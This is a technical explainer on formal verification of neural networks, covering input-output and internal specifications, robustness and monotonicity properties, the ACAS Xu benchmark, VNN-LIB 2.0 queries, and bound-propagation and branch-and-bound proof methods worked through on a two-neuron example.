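# Verifying neural networks: input-output properties, complete specifications and internal states

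## What it means to verify a neural network

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves. It grew out of program verification, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces to Alan Turing's 1949 proof that a short routine for computing factorials always stops with the right answer. A proof about a network needs a specification, a precise statement of what the network must do. It usually also needs a verifier, a program that tries either to prove the statement for all allowed inputs or to find an input that violates it. Researchers have applied verifiers to image classifiers, malware detectors, networks that predict power flows in electricity grids and a network that issues turn advisories to aircraft on a collision course. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared the leading tools on common problems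 since 2020. Thirteen tools entered the latest round, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

### The network as a function

A feed-forward network takes a list of numbers, passes it through a series of layers in one direction and returns another list. The inputs might be the brightness of each pixel in a picture. In a classifier, the outputs are scores, one per label, and the network's answer is the label with the highest score. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the result, z. Much of the verification literature assumes the activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is active when z is positive and outputs z; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero.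 Neurons between the inputs and the outputs are called hidden neurons.

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the values in layer i as

z_i = σ(W_i z_{i−1} + b_i)

where W_i holds the weights, b_i the biases and σ is the activation function. The whole network f is the composition of its layers. Training chooses the weights, and after training they stay fixed, so f is an ordinary mathematical function and one can prove things about it.

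A very small network is enough to show most of the ideas. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = h1 + h2

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0.25, the hidden values are h1 = 0.75 and h2 = 0.25, so y = 1. At x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −1, the sum x1 + x2 is negative, so h1 is inactive, h2 = 1.5 and y = 1.5. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, h1 = 2, h2 = 0 and y = 2.

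The next query is whether y is at most 2.5 for every pair of inputs in the square. All three evaluations satisfy this bound, but the square contains infinitely many points, so a thousand more evaluations would not prove that the bound holds throughout. Proving it requires an argument that covers the whole square.

### Preconditions, postconditions and counterexamples

Most specifications, like this query, combine a precondition on the inputs (here, x1 and x2 are both between −1 and 1) with a postcondition on the output (here, y ≤ 2.5). The specification holds if every input that meets the precondition produces an output that meets the postcondition. Liu and colleagues write this as x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y, where X is the set of allowed inputs and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition but produces an output that violates the postcondition. For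 the small network, that would be a point (x1, x2) in the square where y exceeds 2.5.

A claimed violation is much easier to check than a claimed proof. One counterexample is enough to show that a network violates its specification, and anybody with a copy of the network can confirm it by running the network once. The rules of VNN-COMP rely on this. When one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the second tool must supply an input, which the organisers run through the network themselves. A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict of either kind and loses 150 for a wrong one.

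The competition's results can confuse newcomers because each query file describes a counterexample to the property, and the tool checks whether one exists. The answer "unsat" (unsatisfiable) therefore means that the property holds, and "sat" means that the tool has found a violation.

### Local robustness

The property that researchers have studied most is local robustness, which requires every input within a set distance of a reference input to get the same label. The usual distance is L-infinity, the largest change to any single input number: ‖x − x0‖∞ = max_i |x_i − x0_i|. Let x0 be the reference input, c its label, f_j(x) the network's score for label j, and ε the permitted distance. Local robustness is then the statement

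for every x with ‖x − x0‖∞ ≤ ε: f_c(x) > f_j(x) for every label j ≠ c.

Albarghouthi's running example is a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. The picture has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and ε is 0.1. For this image, the formula means that the score for "7" stays higher than the score for any other digit when each pixel's brightness is independently raised or lowered by up to 0.1. The permitted region contains slightly brighter and darker versions of the 7, as well as versions with any pattern of faint noise. It excludes the same 7 with a drop of ink in the corner, because the ink changes a few pixels by far more than 0.1.

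The margin is the score for c minus the highest rival score. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states the postcondition as a requirement that the margin be positive. Verification then means determining whether the smallest margin in the region is above zero.

A network can be robust without being accurate. For example, one that gives "7" the top score for every picture is perfectly robust around all of them. Song, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks*, therefore define robustness only around inputs that the network already labels correctly.

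Ordinary testing cannot cover the whole region. Even if each pixel could take only two values, its original one and one other, there would be 2^784 pictures to test, a number with 237 digits. Measured accuracy and proved robustness can therefore differ greatly for the same network. Ladner and colleagues give figures for a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, trained specifically to make robustness easier to prove. It correctly labelled 83.54% of the test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. A verifier could prove that the correct label was stable for 66.04% of the images when every pixel could change by up to 2/255 (two steps on the usual 256-level brightness scale). For another 6.58%, the verifier reached its 1,000-second limit without a result.

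Testers can search for the worst input instead of sampling blindly. The standard method is projected gradient descent, which starts at some point in the region and repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most reduces the margin. It often works, and many verifiers run it first to catch false properties quickly. It can also fail badly. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attack nearly everywhere else. They then attacked each network from 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps apiece, added a second suite of attacks, and discarded every planted counterexample that any attack exposed, which left 206. The networks had between 10 and 75 inputs, far fewer than is typical in image recognition. In the two models where the team measured it, the hidden counterexamples lay on average less than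 a thousandth of a unit from a correctly classified input. These networks are artificial, so the result doesn't estimate how often ordinary networks contain such hidden counterexamples. It does show that a strong search can find nothing in a region that contains a counterexample.

### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier may report that a property holds, that it fails, or that the result is unknown. A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property holds. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds.

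Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete because they compute a range that is certain to contain every output the network can produce, but is usually wider than the true range. If the wide range satisfies the postcondition, the true range does too, and the property holds. If the wide range exceeds the limit, the network may never output the values beyond it, so the verifier has to answer "unknown" or analyze the network more closely. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, explain that a sound verifier misses no violations but may raise false alarms. They observe that when recent tools can't provide both soundness and completeness, they mostly give up completeness.

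Definitions of "complete" vary. For Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, a complete verifier only has to return "true" for every true property. A program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" whenever it finds none is therefore complete, although it is unsound. Liu and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a complete verifier never answers "unknown" and reports only real violations.

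Even when a verification method is sound, errors in the software that implements it can produce wrong results. Zhou and colleagues ran established verifiers on their planted counterexamples and found that three of them, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou, reported false properties as proved. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed because they shared a library with a mistaken assumption about pooling layers, which average neighbouring values. The library's developers have since fixed the error.

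The function f also differs from the program that runs in a product. Proofs generally treat f as a calculation with exact real numbers, while computers round, and the rounded result depends on the order of operations. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which under one common rounding rule comes out as 0 from left to right and as 1 if the subtraction comes before the addition. They built networks that detect such differences and change their behaviour in response, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results. These networks were deliberately sabotaged, but they show that a "proved" property has normally been proved only for the mathematical function. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) now makes the assumption explicit in the field's standard query language by requiring whoever writes a query to mark it as real-valued before a verifier may reason in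 exact numbers.

### Constraint, coverage and access

Descriptions of verification work often do not distinguish between what the specification constrains, how much of the domain it covers, and what the checker reads to decide whether the network meets it.

An input-output property constrains only inputs and the outputs they produce. Meng and colleagues note that most specifications in the literature are of this kind. An internal specification also refers to the values of hidden neurons or to which of them are active (an activation pattern). For the small network, "y is at most 2.5" is an input-output property, and "h1 is at most 2" is an internal specification.

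If we double the weights going into h1 and halve the weight coming out of it, the network still computes the same y for every input, so it satisfies the same input-output properties. But h1 now reaches 4 when both inputs are 1, which violates the internal specification. Roy and colleagues take the input-output view by default, on the principle that a query should constrain the function and not the details of a model file. Engineers can then reorganise a model without rewriting its specifications. The new version of the language still lets a query refer to a hidden value, for uses such as reasoning about attention mechanisms or about the encoding that one half of a network passes to the other.

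The precondition determines which inputs a proof covers. A local robustness proof covers only a neighbourhood of one input, so a proof for one picture of a 7 guarantees nothing about the next picture. The query about the small network covers its entire domain. In cersyve, a VNN-COMP benchmark on control systems with two to six state variables, the required properties must also hold throughout a bounded state space. Other properties compare several runs of a network. One is global robustness, the subject of *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026).

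A property can cover every input without specifying the right output for each one. For example, many different functions stay below 2.5 on the square. A complete functional specification is an input-output property that defines the acceptable outputs across the whole intended domain. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the one in "complete verifier". Albarghouthi considers such a specification unrealistic for tasks like recognising cats, because nobody can define the task mathematically.

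Most verifiers need access to a network's weights, even when the property they check mentions only inputs and outputs, because they use the weights to reason through the hidden layers. Meng and colleagues state this white-box setting as an assumption of their whole survey. Song and colleagues treat it as a practical obstacle, because companies guard their weights. They propose a cryptographic protocol that lets the owner of a model and the owner of the data compute a robustness bound together without revealing the model or the data to each other. Every step of that calculation still uses the weights.

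Black-box checking is the exception, because it runs the network on chosen inputs without reading its weights. Among the thirteen tools in VNN-COMP 2026, only SobolBox relies on it entirely. SobolBox samples the input region, adjusts the most promising samples to make their outputs more extreme, and reports "unsat" if all the outputs it has seen stay within the limits. Its developer describes those verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", since the sampled outputs may not cover the full range and a violation may lie in the part that was missed. A black-box checker that had tried only the three points above could not distinguish the small network from one that gives the same outputs at those points but exceeds 2.5 somewhere between them, whereas a verifier that reads the weights could.

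## Kinds of input-output property

Local robustness means that small changes to one reference input don't change its label. Engineers also want other guarantees, such as that a controller's output stays within limits or that a compressed network behaves like the original. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018) surveyed such requirements and sorted them by meaning, and then by how many runs of the network it takes to recognise a violation.

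### Output-range rules and the ACAS Xu networks

An output-range rule limits the output over a whole region of inputs. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet*, give an example from adaptive cruise control. The network receives the car's speed x1, the relative speed x2 of the car in front and the distance x3 between them, and suggests an acceleration y. The rule is

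0 ≤ x1 ≤ 50, −50 ≤ x2 ≤ 50, 0 ≤ x3 ≤ 150 ⇒ −3 ≤ y ≤ 1.

Unlike local robustness, this rule has no reference input. The limits on y come from the production cruise control that the network is supposed to imitate.

Since 2017, researchers have reused one set of such rules for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues horizontal turn advisories. Its developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about whether it would fit in the memory of certified avionics hardware. They then trained 45 small networks to replace the table, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Together, the networks take up less than 3 MB.

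Each network has five inputs: the distance ρ to the other aircraft (the intruder) in feet, the angle θ to the intruder and the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own, both in radians, and the two aircraft's speeds, v_own and v_int, in feet per second. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system picks the option with the lowest score, whereas classifiers conventionally pick the highest.

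*Reluplex* (2017), the paper that introduced a verifier of the same name, defined ten properties of these networks. Property 3 is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960
⇒ "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

Here the intruder is almost straight ahead and flying almost straight at the aircraft. They approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and would meet in under a second, so "no turn needed" is the wrong advice. The property rules out only that answer and doesn't specify which turn is right.

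| Property | Situation | Required output | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Clear-of-conflict score at most 1500 | Proved for 41 networks, timeout on 4 |
| 2 | As in property 1 | Clear of conflict is not the worst advisory | Proved for 1 network, violated by 35 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Clear of conflict is not the best advisory | Proved for 42 networks |
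| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away but slower | Clear of conflict is not the best advisory | Proved for 42 networks |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Proved |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict | Proved |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Timeout |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | Violated |
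| 9 | Intruder near, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | Proved |
| 10 | Intruder far away, previous advisory strong left | Clear of conflict | Proved |

Properties 5 to 10 each concern a single network. Properties 2 and 8 were violated, for different reasons. The counterexample to property 8 revealed a defect in the network, whose output for that input differed from the lookup table's. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network. Property 2 was violated because its specification was wrong. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so "clear of conflict" can score worst even when the intruder is far away, and the team decided that this was acceptable.

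VNN-COMP still uses the ten properties. It checks the first four on all 45 networks, which gives 186 queries in all.

### Properties that compare two runs

Monotonicity requires that raising certain inputs never lowers the output:

for all x, x′: x ≼ x′ ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

where x ≼ x′ means that x′ is at least as high as x in the chosen inputs and equal to it in the others. Seshia and colleagues use the example of a loan model: if two applicants differ only in income and the poorer one gets the loan, the richer one should too. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), regulation imposes rules of this kind in credit scoring and insurance pricing.

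The small network from the previous section, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), is monotone in x1, because raising x1 can't lower either hidden value. It isn't monotone in x2. With x1 = 0.5, raising x2 from −1 to 0.25 lowers y from 1.5 to 1. Detecting this violation requires comparing the two runs, because neither output is wrong by itself.

Seshia and colleagues borrow two terms from program verification for this difference. A single run can violate a trace property, whereas a violation of a hyperproperty shows only in a set of runs. All ten ACAS Xu properties are trace properties, including property 7, whose precondition covers the full range of distances and angles. A trace property can therefore apply to a very large domain.

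Local robustness is also a trace property, although its definition seems to compare two inputs. The reference input x0 is fixed, so its label is a known constant c, and a single run on a perturbed input can show a violation. Monotonicity also has a local version. In a VNN-COMP benchmark from Collins Aerospace, networks estimate the remaining useful life of an aircraft component, and the monotonicity queries cover only shifts of 5% to 20% from a given data point.

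Global robustness drops the fixed reference input and lets both inputs vary. In the version that *Reluplex* defines, close inputs must produce close scores:

for all x, x′: ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ ⇒ |f_j(x) − f_j(x′)| ≤ ε for every output j.

The small network satisfies this with ε = 2δ. Depending on which hidden neurons are active, y equals 2x1, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 0, and none of these changes by more than twice the largest change in an input.

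The definition limits scores rather than labels because, on a domain without gaps, only a classifier that always gives the same label could satisfy the same requirement on labels. That requirement would be that every two inputs within δ of each other get the same label. If two inputs anywhere in the domain had different labels, they could be connected by a series of steps shorter than δ. The label would have to change at some step, and the two ends of that step would violate the requirement.

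The choice between scores and labels also matters for robustness around a single input. Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared several definitions in use. Classification robustness requires the correct label throughout the region. Standard robustness limits how far the outputs may move from f(x0). Lipschitz robustness requires the outputs to move by at most L times the distance the input moves, which implies standard robustness with a limit of L times the radius of the region. The team trained small networks on pictures of clothing and checked each definition with the verifier Marabou. The network trained for Lipschitz robustness satisfied the standard definition on 100% of the test images, classification robustness on 34%, and the Lipschitz definition on none, so a claim that a network is "robust" is hard to interpret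 without knowing which definition was used.

To check a property of two runs, a verifier can combine two copies of the network into one larger network. The copies have the same weights but separate inputs. Doubling the small network gives four inputs and four hidden neurons, and doubling an ACAS Xu network gives ten inputs and 600 ReLU neurons. A constraint such as ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ δ links the two sets of inputs, and the hyperproperty becomes a trace property of the combined network.

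Because of this construction, Seshia and colleagues considered such properties "in theory" not much harder to verify than ordinary ones, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* puts monotonicity in the same complexity class as robustness certification. In practice, however, *Reluplex* could prove global robustness only for small networks in 2017, because the number of ReLU neurons doubles and the two inputs can lie anywhere in the domain.

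Several definitions of fairness also compare runs. Counterfactual fairness requires the prediction to stay the same when a sensitive attribute, such as a loan applicant's sex, changes. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar outcomes. The verification tool described in *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) checks both and reports the proportion of inputs for which it could certify them. Demographic parity instead requires that the probability of an outcome not depend on the sensitive attribute. This requirement concerns the distribution of inputs, so no single pair of applicants can refute it.

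### Equivalence of two networks

Engineers often change a network after testing it. They retrain it on new data, or quantise it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. They may then want a proof that the new network g stays close to the old network f:

for every x ∈ X: |f_j(x) − g_j(x)| ≤ ε for every output j.

If we round the weight on h2 in the small network from 1 down to 0.9, the outputs differ by 0.1 × h2. Since h2 is at most 2 on the square, the two networks are equivalent there with ε = 0.2. Both receive the same x, so a verifier needs two sets of hidden neurons but only one set of inputs. The proof establishes only that the networks agree to within ε, so if f gives a dangerous answer somewhere, g may well give it too.

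Tumlin and colleagues fix an input and check a related property for every network whose weights lie within given intervals. In one test on MNIST digits, every weight in one layer could shift by up to 0.2% of that layer's weight range, which corresponds to the rounding error of 8-bit storage. Their tool proved the classification safe for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method.

### Changes in the scene

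The L-infinity distance works well for faint noise but badly for many ordinary changes to an image. Slanting a handwritten 7 slightly (a shear) can turn pixels at the edge of the stroke from black to white. An ε large enough to allow that change would also allow almost any other picture.

Seshia and colleagues propose describing the scene instead of the pixels. Let s be a list of meaningful quantities, such as the angle of the slant, and let R be a procedure that renders s as an image. Their semantic robustness property requires similar scenes to produce similar outputs, for all pairs of scenes. Verification queries usually use a local version, with a reference scene s0 and its label c:

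for every s with ‖s − s0‖ ≤ r: f(R(s)) has label c.

If R is a neural network, engineers can connect its output to the input of f and verify the two as a single network. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generative network takes an MNIST digit and a code describing a shear distortion, then passes the sheared digit to a classifier. The original digit stays fixed while the code varies within a small ball. In another benchmark, the generator draws a camera image of a vehicle ahead from the distance to the vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network uses the image to estimate the distance, and the estimate must stay close to the distance given to the generator.

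Such a proof covers only the images the generator can produce. If it produces poor images of slanted digits, the proof guarantees little about real slanted handwriting.

The MetaRoom benchmark covers camera motion without including a generator in the query. Its developers projected images of indoor scenes from a dense cloud of 3D points while moving the camera by a tiny amount, such as a hundredth of a millimetre. They recorded the minimum and maximum of each of the 5,376 pixel values, and the verifier receives only these limits. One number describes the motion, but the limits define a box in which every pixel value varies independently. A proof for the box also covers the motion if the recorded limits are correct. A counterexample is harder to interpret because it may be an image that no camera position would produce.

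### Writing a property for a verifier

VNN-LIB, the field's standard query language, keeps the property in one file and the network in another. In version 2.0, the query whether the small network's output stays at or below 2.5 looks like this, without the opening line that gives the version:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
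(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 2.5))
```

Numbering starts at zero, so X[0] is x1 and X[1] is x2. The first four assertions restrict the input to the square. The last states the opposite of the desired property. The property is that y ≤ 2.5 for every x in the square, so its negation is that some x in the square has y > 2.5. A solver searches for values that make all the assertions true, so "unsat" means that no such x exists, which proves the property. A mistake in the query can also produce "unsat". For example, if somebody swaps two limits so that no input satisfies the precondition, no counterexample exists, whatever the network does.

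This convention took time to settle. In describing the first version of the language, Demarchi and colleagues wrote the cruise-control rule as the behaviour they wanted, an acceleration between −3 and 1. A tool that interpreted those lines as describing a counterexample would report a violation as soon as it found an input that gave an acceleration in that range. Version 2.0 removes the ambiguity by formally defining a query as satisfiable exactly when some input makes every assertion true.

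Version 1.0 could describe only one network, with one input and one output list. Users who needed to express other properties changed the network itself. For example, one benchmark compares a controller's output with a linear function of its input, so its developers added a connection that carries the input values through to the output, where the query could refer to them. To compare two runs, users merged two copies of the network into one file. Roy and colleagues object that the verified file is then no longer the one that runs in the product, and that the solver can't reuse results about one copy for the other.

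Daggitt (2025) announced the new standard in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. A query can now declare several networks and state how they are related. The following one concerns monotonicity of the small network in x2 (eight more assertions, left out here, keep A and C inside the square):

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network f-copy
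  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))
(assert (== A[0] C[0]))
(assert (<= A[1] C[1]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

The answer is "sat" because the pair found earlier, A = (0.5, −1) and C = (0.5, 0.25), gives B = 1.5 and D = 1, which satisfies every assertion. The "equal-to" line guarantees that both declarations refer to the same model file, so the solver can transfer bounds from one copy to the other. For checking equivalence after retraining or quantisation, "isomorphic-to" declares two networks with the same structure but different weights.

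Every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 came with a version 2.0 specification. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools handled most of these and fell back on version 1.0 when they found a construct they did not recognize.

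## How a verifier proves an input-output property

The small network from the first section is enough to follow a proof from start to finish. It computes

h1 = ReLU(z1), with z1 = x1 + x2

h2 = ReLU(z2), with z2 = x1 − x2

y = h1 + h2

for x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, and the property is y ≤ 2.5. To prove it, a verifier needs an upper limit on y of 2.5 or less that holds at every point of the square.

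### Interval bounds

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, which replaces each number with a range and computes the range of every neuron, layer by layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a range by its centre μ and its radius r. A layer with weights W and biases b turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. The new range runs from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to the two ends of a range gives the range of its output.

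Both inputs of the small network have centre 0 and radius 1. z1 has weights 1 and 1, and z2 has weights 1 and −1. Both z1 and z2 therefore have centre 0 and radius 2, so they lie between −2 and 2. ReLU turns this range into 0 to 2, and adding the two hidden values puts y between 0 and 4.

The limit of 4 is correct but too high to prove the property. It would be reached only if h1 and h2 were both 2 at the same input, but h1 is 2 only at (1, 1), where h2 is 0, and h2 is 2 only at (1, −1), where h1 is 0. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) attributes the looseness of interval bounds to ignoring such dependencies. The error grows with depth because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

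The ranges also show which neurons can change state. A neuron is always active if z is never negative in the region, and always inactive if z is never positive. Otherwise it is undecided ("unstable" in much of the literature). *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) identifies undecided ReLUs as the main source of imprecision in this kind of analysis. Both hidden neurons of the small network are undecided on the full square.

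### Linear bounds

A verifier can keep track of some dependencies by bounding each neuron with a linear expression instead of two numbers. An active or inactive neuron is already linear. For an undecided neuron, let l be the lower limit on z and u the upper limit, with l < 0 < u. The graph of ReLU over this range is flat up to zero and then rises with slope 1, so it never goes above the straight line that joins its two ends, (l, 0) and (u, u):

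ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) for every z in [l, u].

It also never falls below 0 or below z. The three lines enclose a triangle, and researchers call this approximation the triangle relaxation.

In the small network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, which gives

h1 ≤ 2(z1 + 2)/4 = (x1 + x2)/2 + 1

h2 ≤ 2(z2 + 2)/4 = (x1 − x2)/2 + 1

y ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The x2 terms cancel, which does not happen with interval bounds, so the limit falls from 4 to 3. It is still above 2.5 because the line allows hidden values larger than the true ones. At (1, 0), for example, both sums are 1, so each hidden value is 1, but the line allows 1.5.

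This calculation used only the upper line because both hidden values enter y with positive weights. A lower limit on y, or a negative weight, requires a line below the ReLU. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) builds on a bound propagation method called CROWN, which uses ReLU(z) ≥ αz, valid for any slope α from 0 to 1. In the small network, setting α = 1 for both neurons gives y ≥ 2x1, which guarantees only that y ≥ −2, while α = 0 gives the exact bound y ≥ 0. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing them in the direction that improves the bound. The verifier can stop adjusting at any time and remain sound, because every slope in the permitted range gives a valid bound.

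In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output. It writes the output in terms of the last hidden layer, replaces each ReLU there with a suitable line, and repeats the substitution until only the inputs remain. It needs the bounds l and u for every undecided neuron beforehand, and it can compute them the same way, by treating each hidden neuron as the output.

A verifier can also pass the lines of all the triangles to a linear programming solver, which finds the best limit they jointly allow. This is slower, and for the small network the limit is still 3. Interval bounds, CROWN and linear programming are sound but incomplete, and none of them proves this property on its own.

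### Splitting on neurons

An undecided ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so the verifier can remove the approximation by treating the two sides as separate cases. It starts with h1.

If h1 is inactive, then x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and h1 = 0. The output is then y = h2, which interval bounds already limit to at most 2. This case is finished, and the verifier doesn't need to decide whether h2 is active.

If h1 is active, then h1 = x1 + x2. With the linear bound on h2, the output satisfies

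y ≤ x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1 ≤ 3.

That is no better than before, so the verifier splits on h2 within this case:

- With h1 active and h2 inactive, y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2.
- With both active, y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1 ≤ 2.

The three cases cover the whole square, so y never exceeds 2 and the property holds. The network outputs 2 at (1, 1), so 2 is its exact maximum on the square. If the property were y ≤ 1.9, the verifier would use the same cases to find (1, 1) and report it as a counterexample.

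Neuron splitting works well here because it cuts the square along its two diagonals, x1 + x2 = 0 and x1 − x2 = 0, which are the only lines where the slope of y changes. Within each of the four resulting triangles, the network is a linear function.

### Splitting the inputs

A verifier can instead divide the square into smaller boxes and bound y separately in each one. Smaller boxes give narrower ranges for z1 and z2, and therefore smaller triangles.

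Suppose it first halves the range of x2. In the upper half, where x2 lies between 0 and 1, z1 lies between −1 and 2, and z2 between −2 and 1. The linear bounds become

h1 ≤ 2(z1 + 1)/3

h2 ≤ (z2 + 2)/3

y ≤ x1 + x2/3 + 4/3 ≤ 8/3.

The lower half gives the same limit by symmetry. Since 8/3 is about 2.67, the verifier has to divide further. Halving the range of x1 as well produces four quarter-boxes:

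| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Linear bound on y | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | active | undecided | 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | undecided | active | 1.5x1 − 0.5x2 + 0.5 | 2.5 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | undecided | inactive | 0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 0.5 | 1 |
| −1 to 0 | −1 to 0 | inactive | undecided | 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 + 0.5 | 1 |

All four limits are at most 2.5, so the property holds, though the largest limit is exactly 2.5. The number of boxes needed depends on the order of the cuts. Halving x1 first gives a limit of 4/3 for the left half of the square, which then needs no further cut, so three boxes would have been enough.

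The difference between splitting the input box and splitting neurons is larger for a stricter property. Consider a box with its corner at (1, 1) that extends a distance a in x1 and b in x2. In this box z2 ranges from −a to b. At the corner h2 is 0, but its linear upper bound is ab/(a + b), so the limit on y is at least 2 + ab/(a + b). For the first half-box, a = 2 and b = 1, which gives 8/3. For a square box with side d, the limit is 2 + d/2, so proving y ≤ 2.01 requires a corner box with sides of at most 0.02. The property y ≤ 2 is also true, and neuron splitting proves it in three cases, but no finite number of input cuts can prove it with these bounds.

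### Branch and bound

Both proofs are examples of branch and bound, which splits a query into cases and bounds each until all are proved or one fails. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several earlier verifiers were special cases of this procedure. The verifier keeps a list of open subproblems. It takes one, splits it and computes a bound for each part. It discards the parts whose bounds prove the property and adds the others to the list. It also evaluates the network at actual points, since any of them may be a counterexample. If the list becomes empty, the property holds.

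The general version of the procedure finds the network's minimum output. It stops when the best value found and the guaranteed lower limit differ by less than a small tolerance. The tolerance is useful for input splitting, where the limit can approach the true minimum without reaching it. Neuron splitting on a ReLU network ends after finitely many splits even without a tolerance, because a subproblem with no undecided neurons is a linear program that can be solved exactly. But the number of subproblems can double with each neuron split, so practical verifiers depend on proving most of them early.

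The splits form a tree, with the original query at the root. Ren and colleagues studied how the bound changes along its branches. Under some bounding methods, a split can never make the bound worse, but in α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, it occasionally does because the tool searches again for the best slopes after each split. In tests on five networks, between 96.6% and 99.9% of the steps from a subproblem to one of its parts left the bound at least as good. Because the bound rarely gets worse, their method applies several splits at once and then searches back along the branch for the first subproblem it can prove.

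The verifier's choice of which neuron to split on affects the size of the tree. *Learning to Split* (Swisa and Katz, 2025) illustrates this with a network that has two hidden neurons, ReLU(2x1) and ReLU(x1 − x2), where x1 lies between −1 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 1. If the verifier starts by assuming that the first neuron is inactive, x1 is at most 0, so x1 − x2 is also at most 0 and the second neuron must be inactive too. If it starts by assuming that the second neuron is inactive, this implies only that x1 ≤ x2, and the first neuron can still be in either state.

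Verifiers use rules of thumb to choose which neuron to split. BaBSR, a rule from Bunel and colleagues, quickly estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound and selects the one with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching, or FSB, computes actual bounds for a few of the best candidates before selecting one. When Wang and colleagues tested both rules with the same bounding method on one image classifier, verification took an average of 509,609 subproblems per query with BaBSR and 208,018 with FSB.

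Swisa and Katz used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose each split, starting from examples set by existing rules. After each split, the program received a penalty equal to the size of the search that followed divided by the size of the largest search possible from that point. On queries about the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the learned rule shortened average solving times by 6% to 56%, depending on the queries and the rule it replaced.

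### Exact encodings

Another approach translates the network and the query into a form that an existing kind of solver accepts. Albarghouthi encodes a ReLU as a pair of logical statements. For h1 they are

(z1 > 0 ⇒ h1 = z1) and (z1 ≤ 0 ⇒ h1 = 0).

The solver receives the ReLU statements for every neuron, the equations for z1, z2 and y, the limits on the inputs, and the negated property y > 2.5, as in a VNN-LIB query. Without the ReLU statements, this would be a system of linear inequalities, which solvers handle efficiently. The problem is hard because the ReLU statements contain alternatives.

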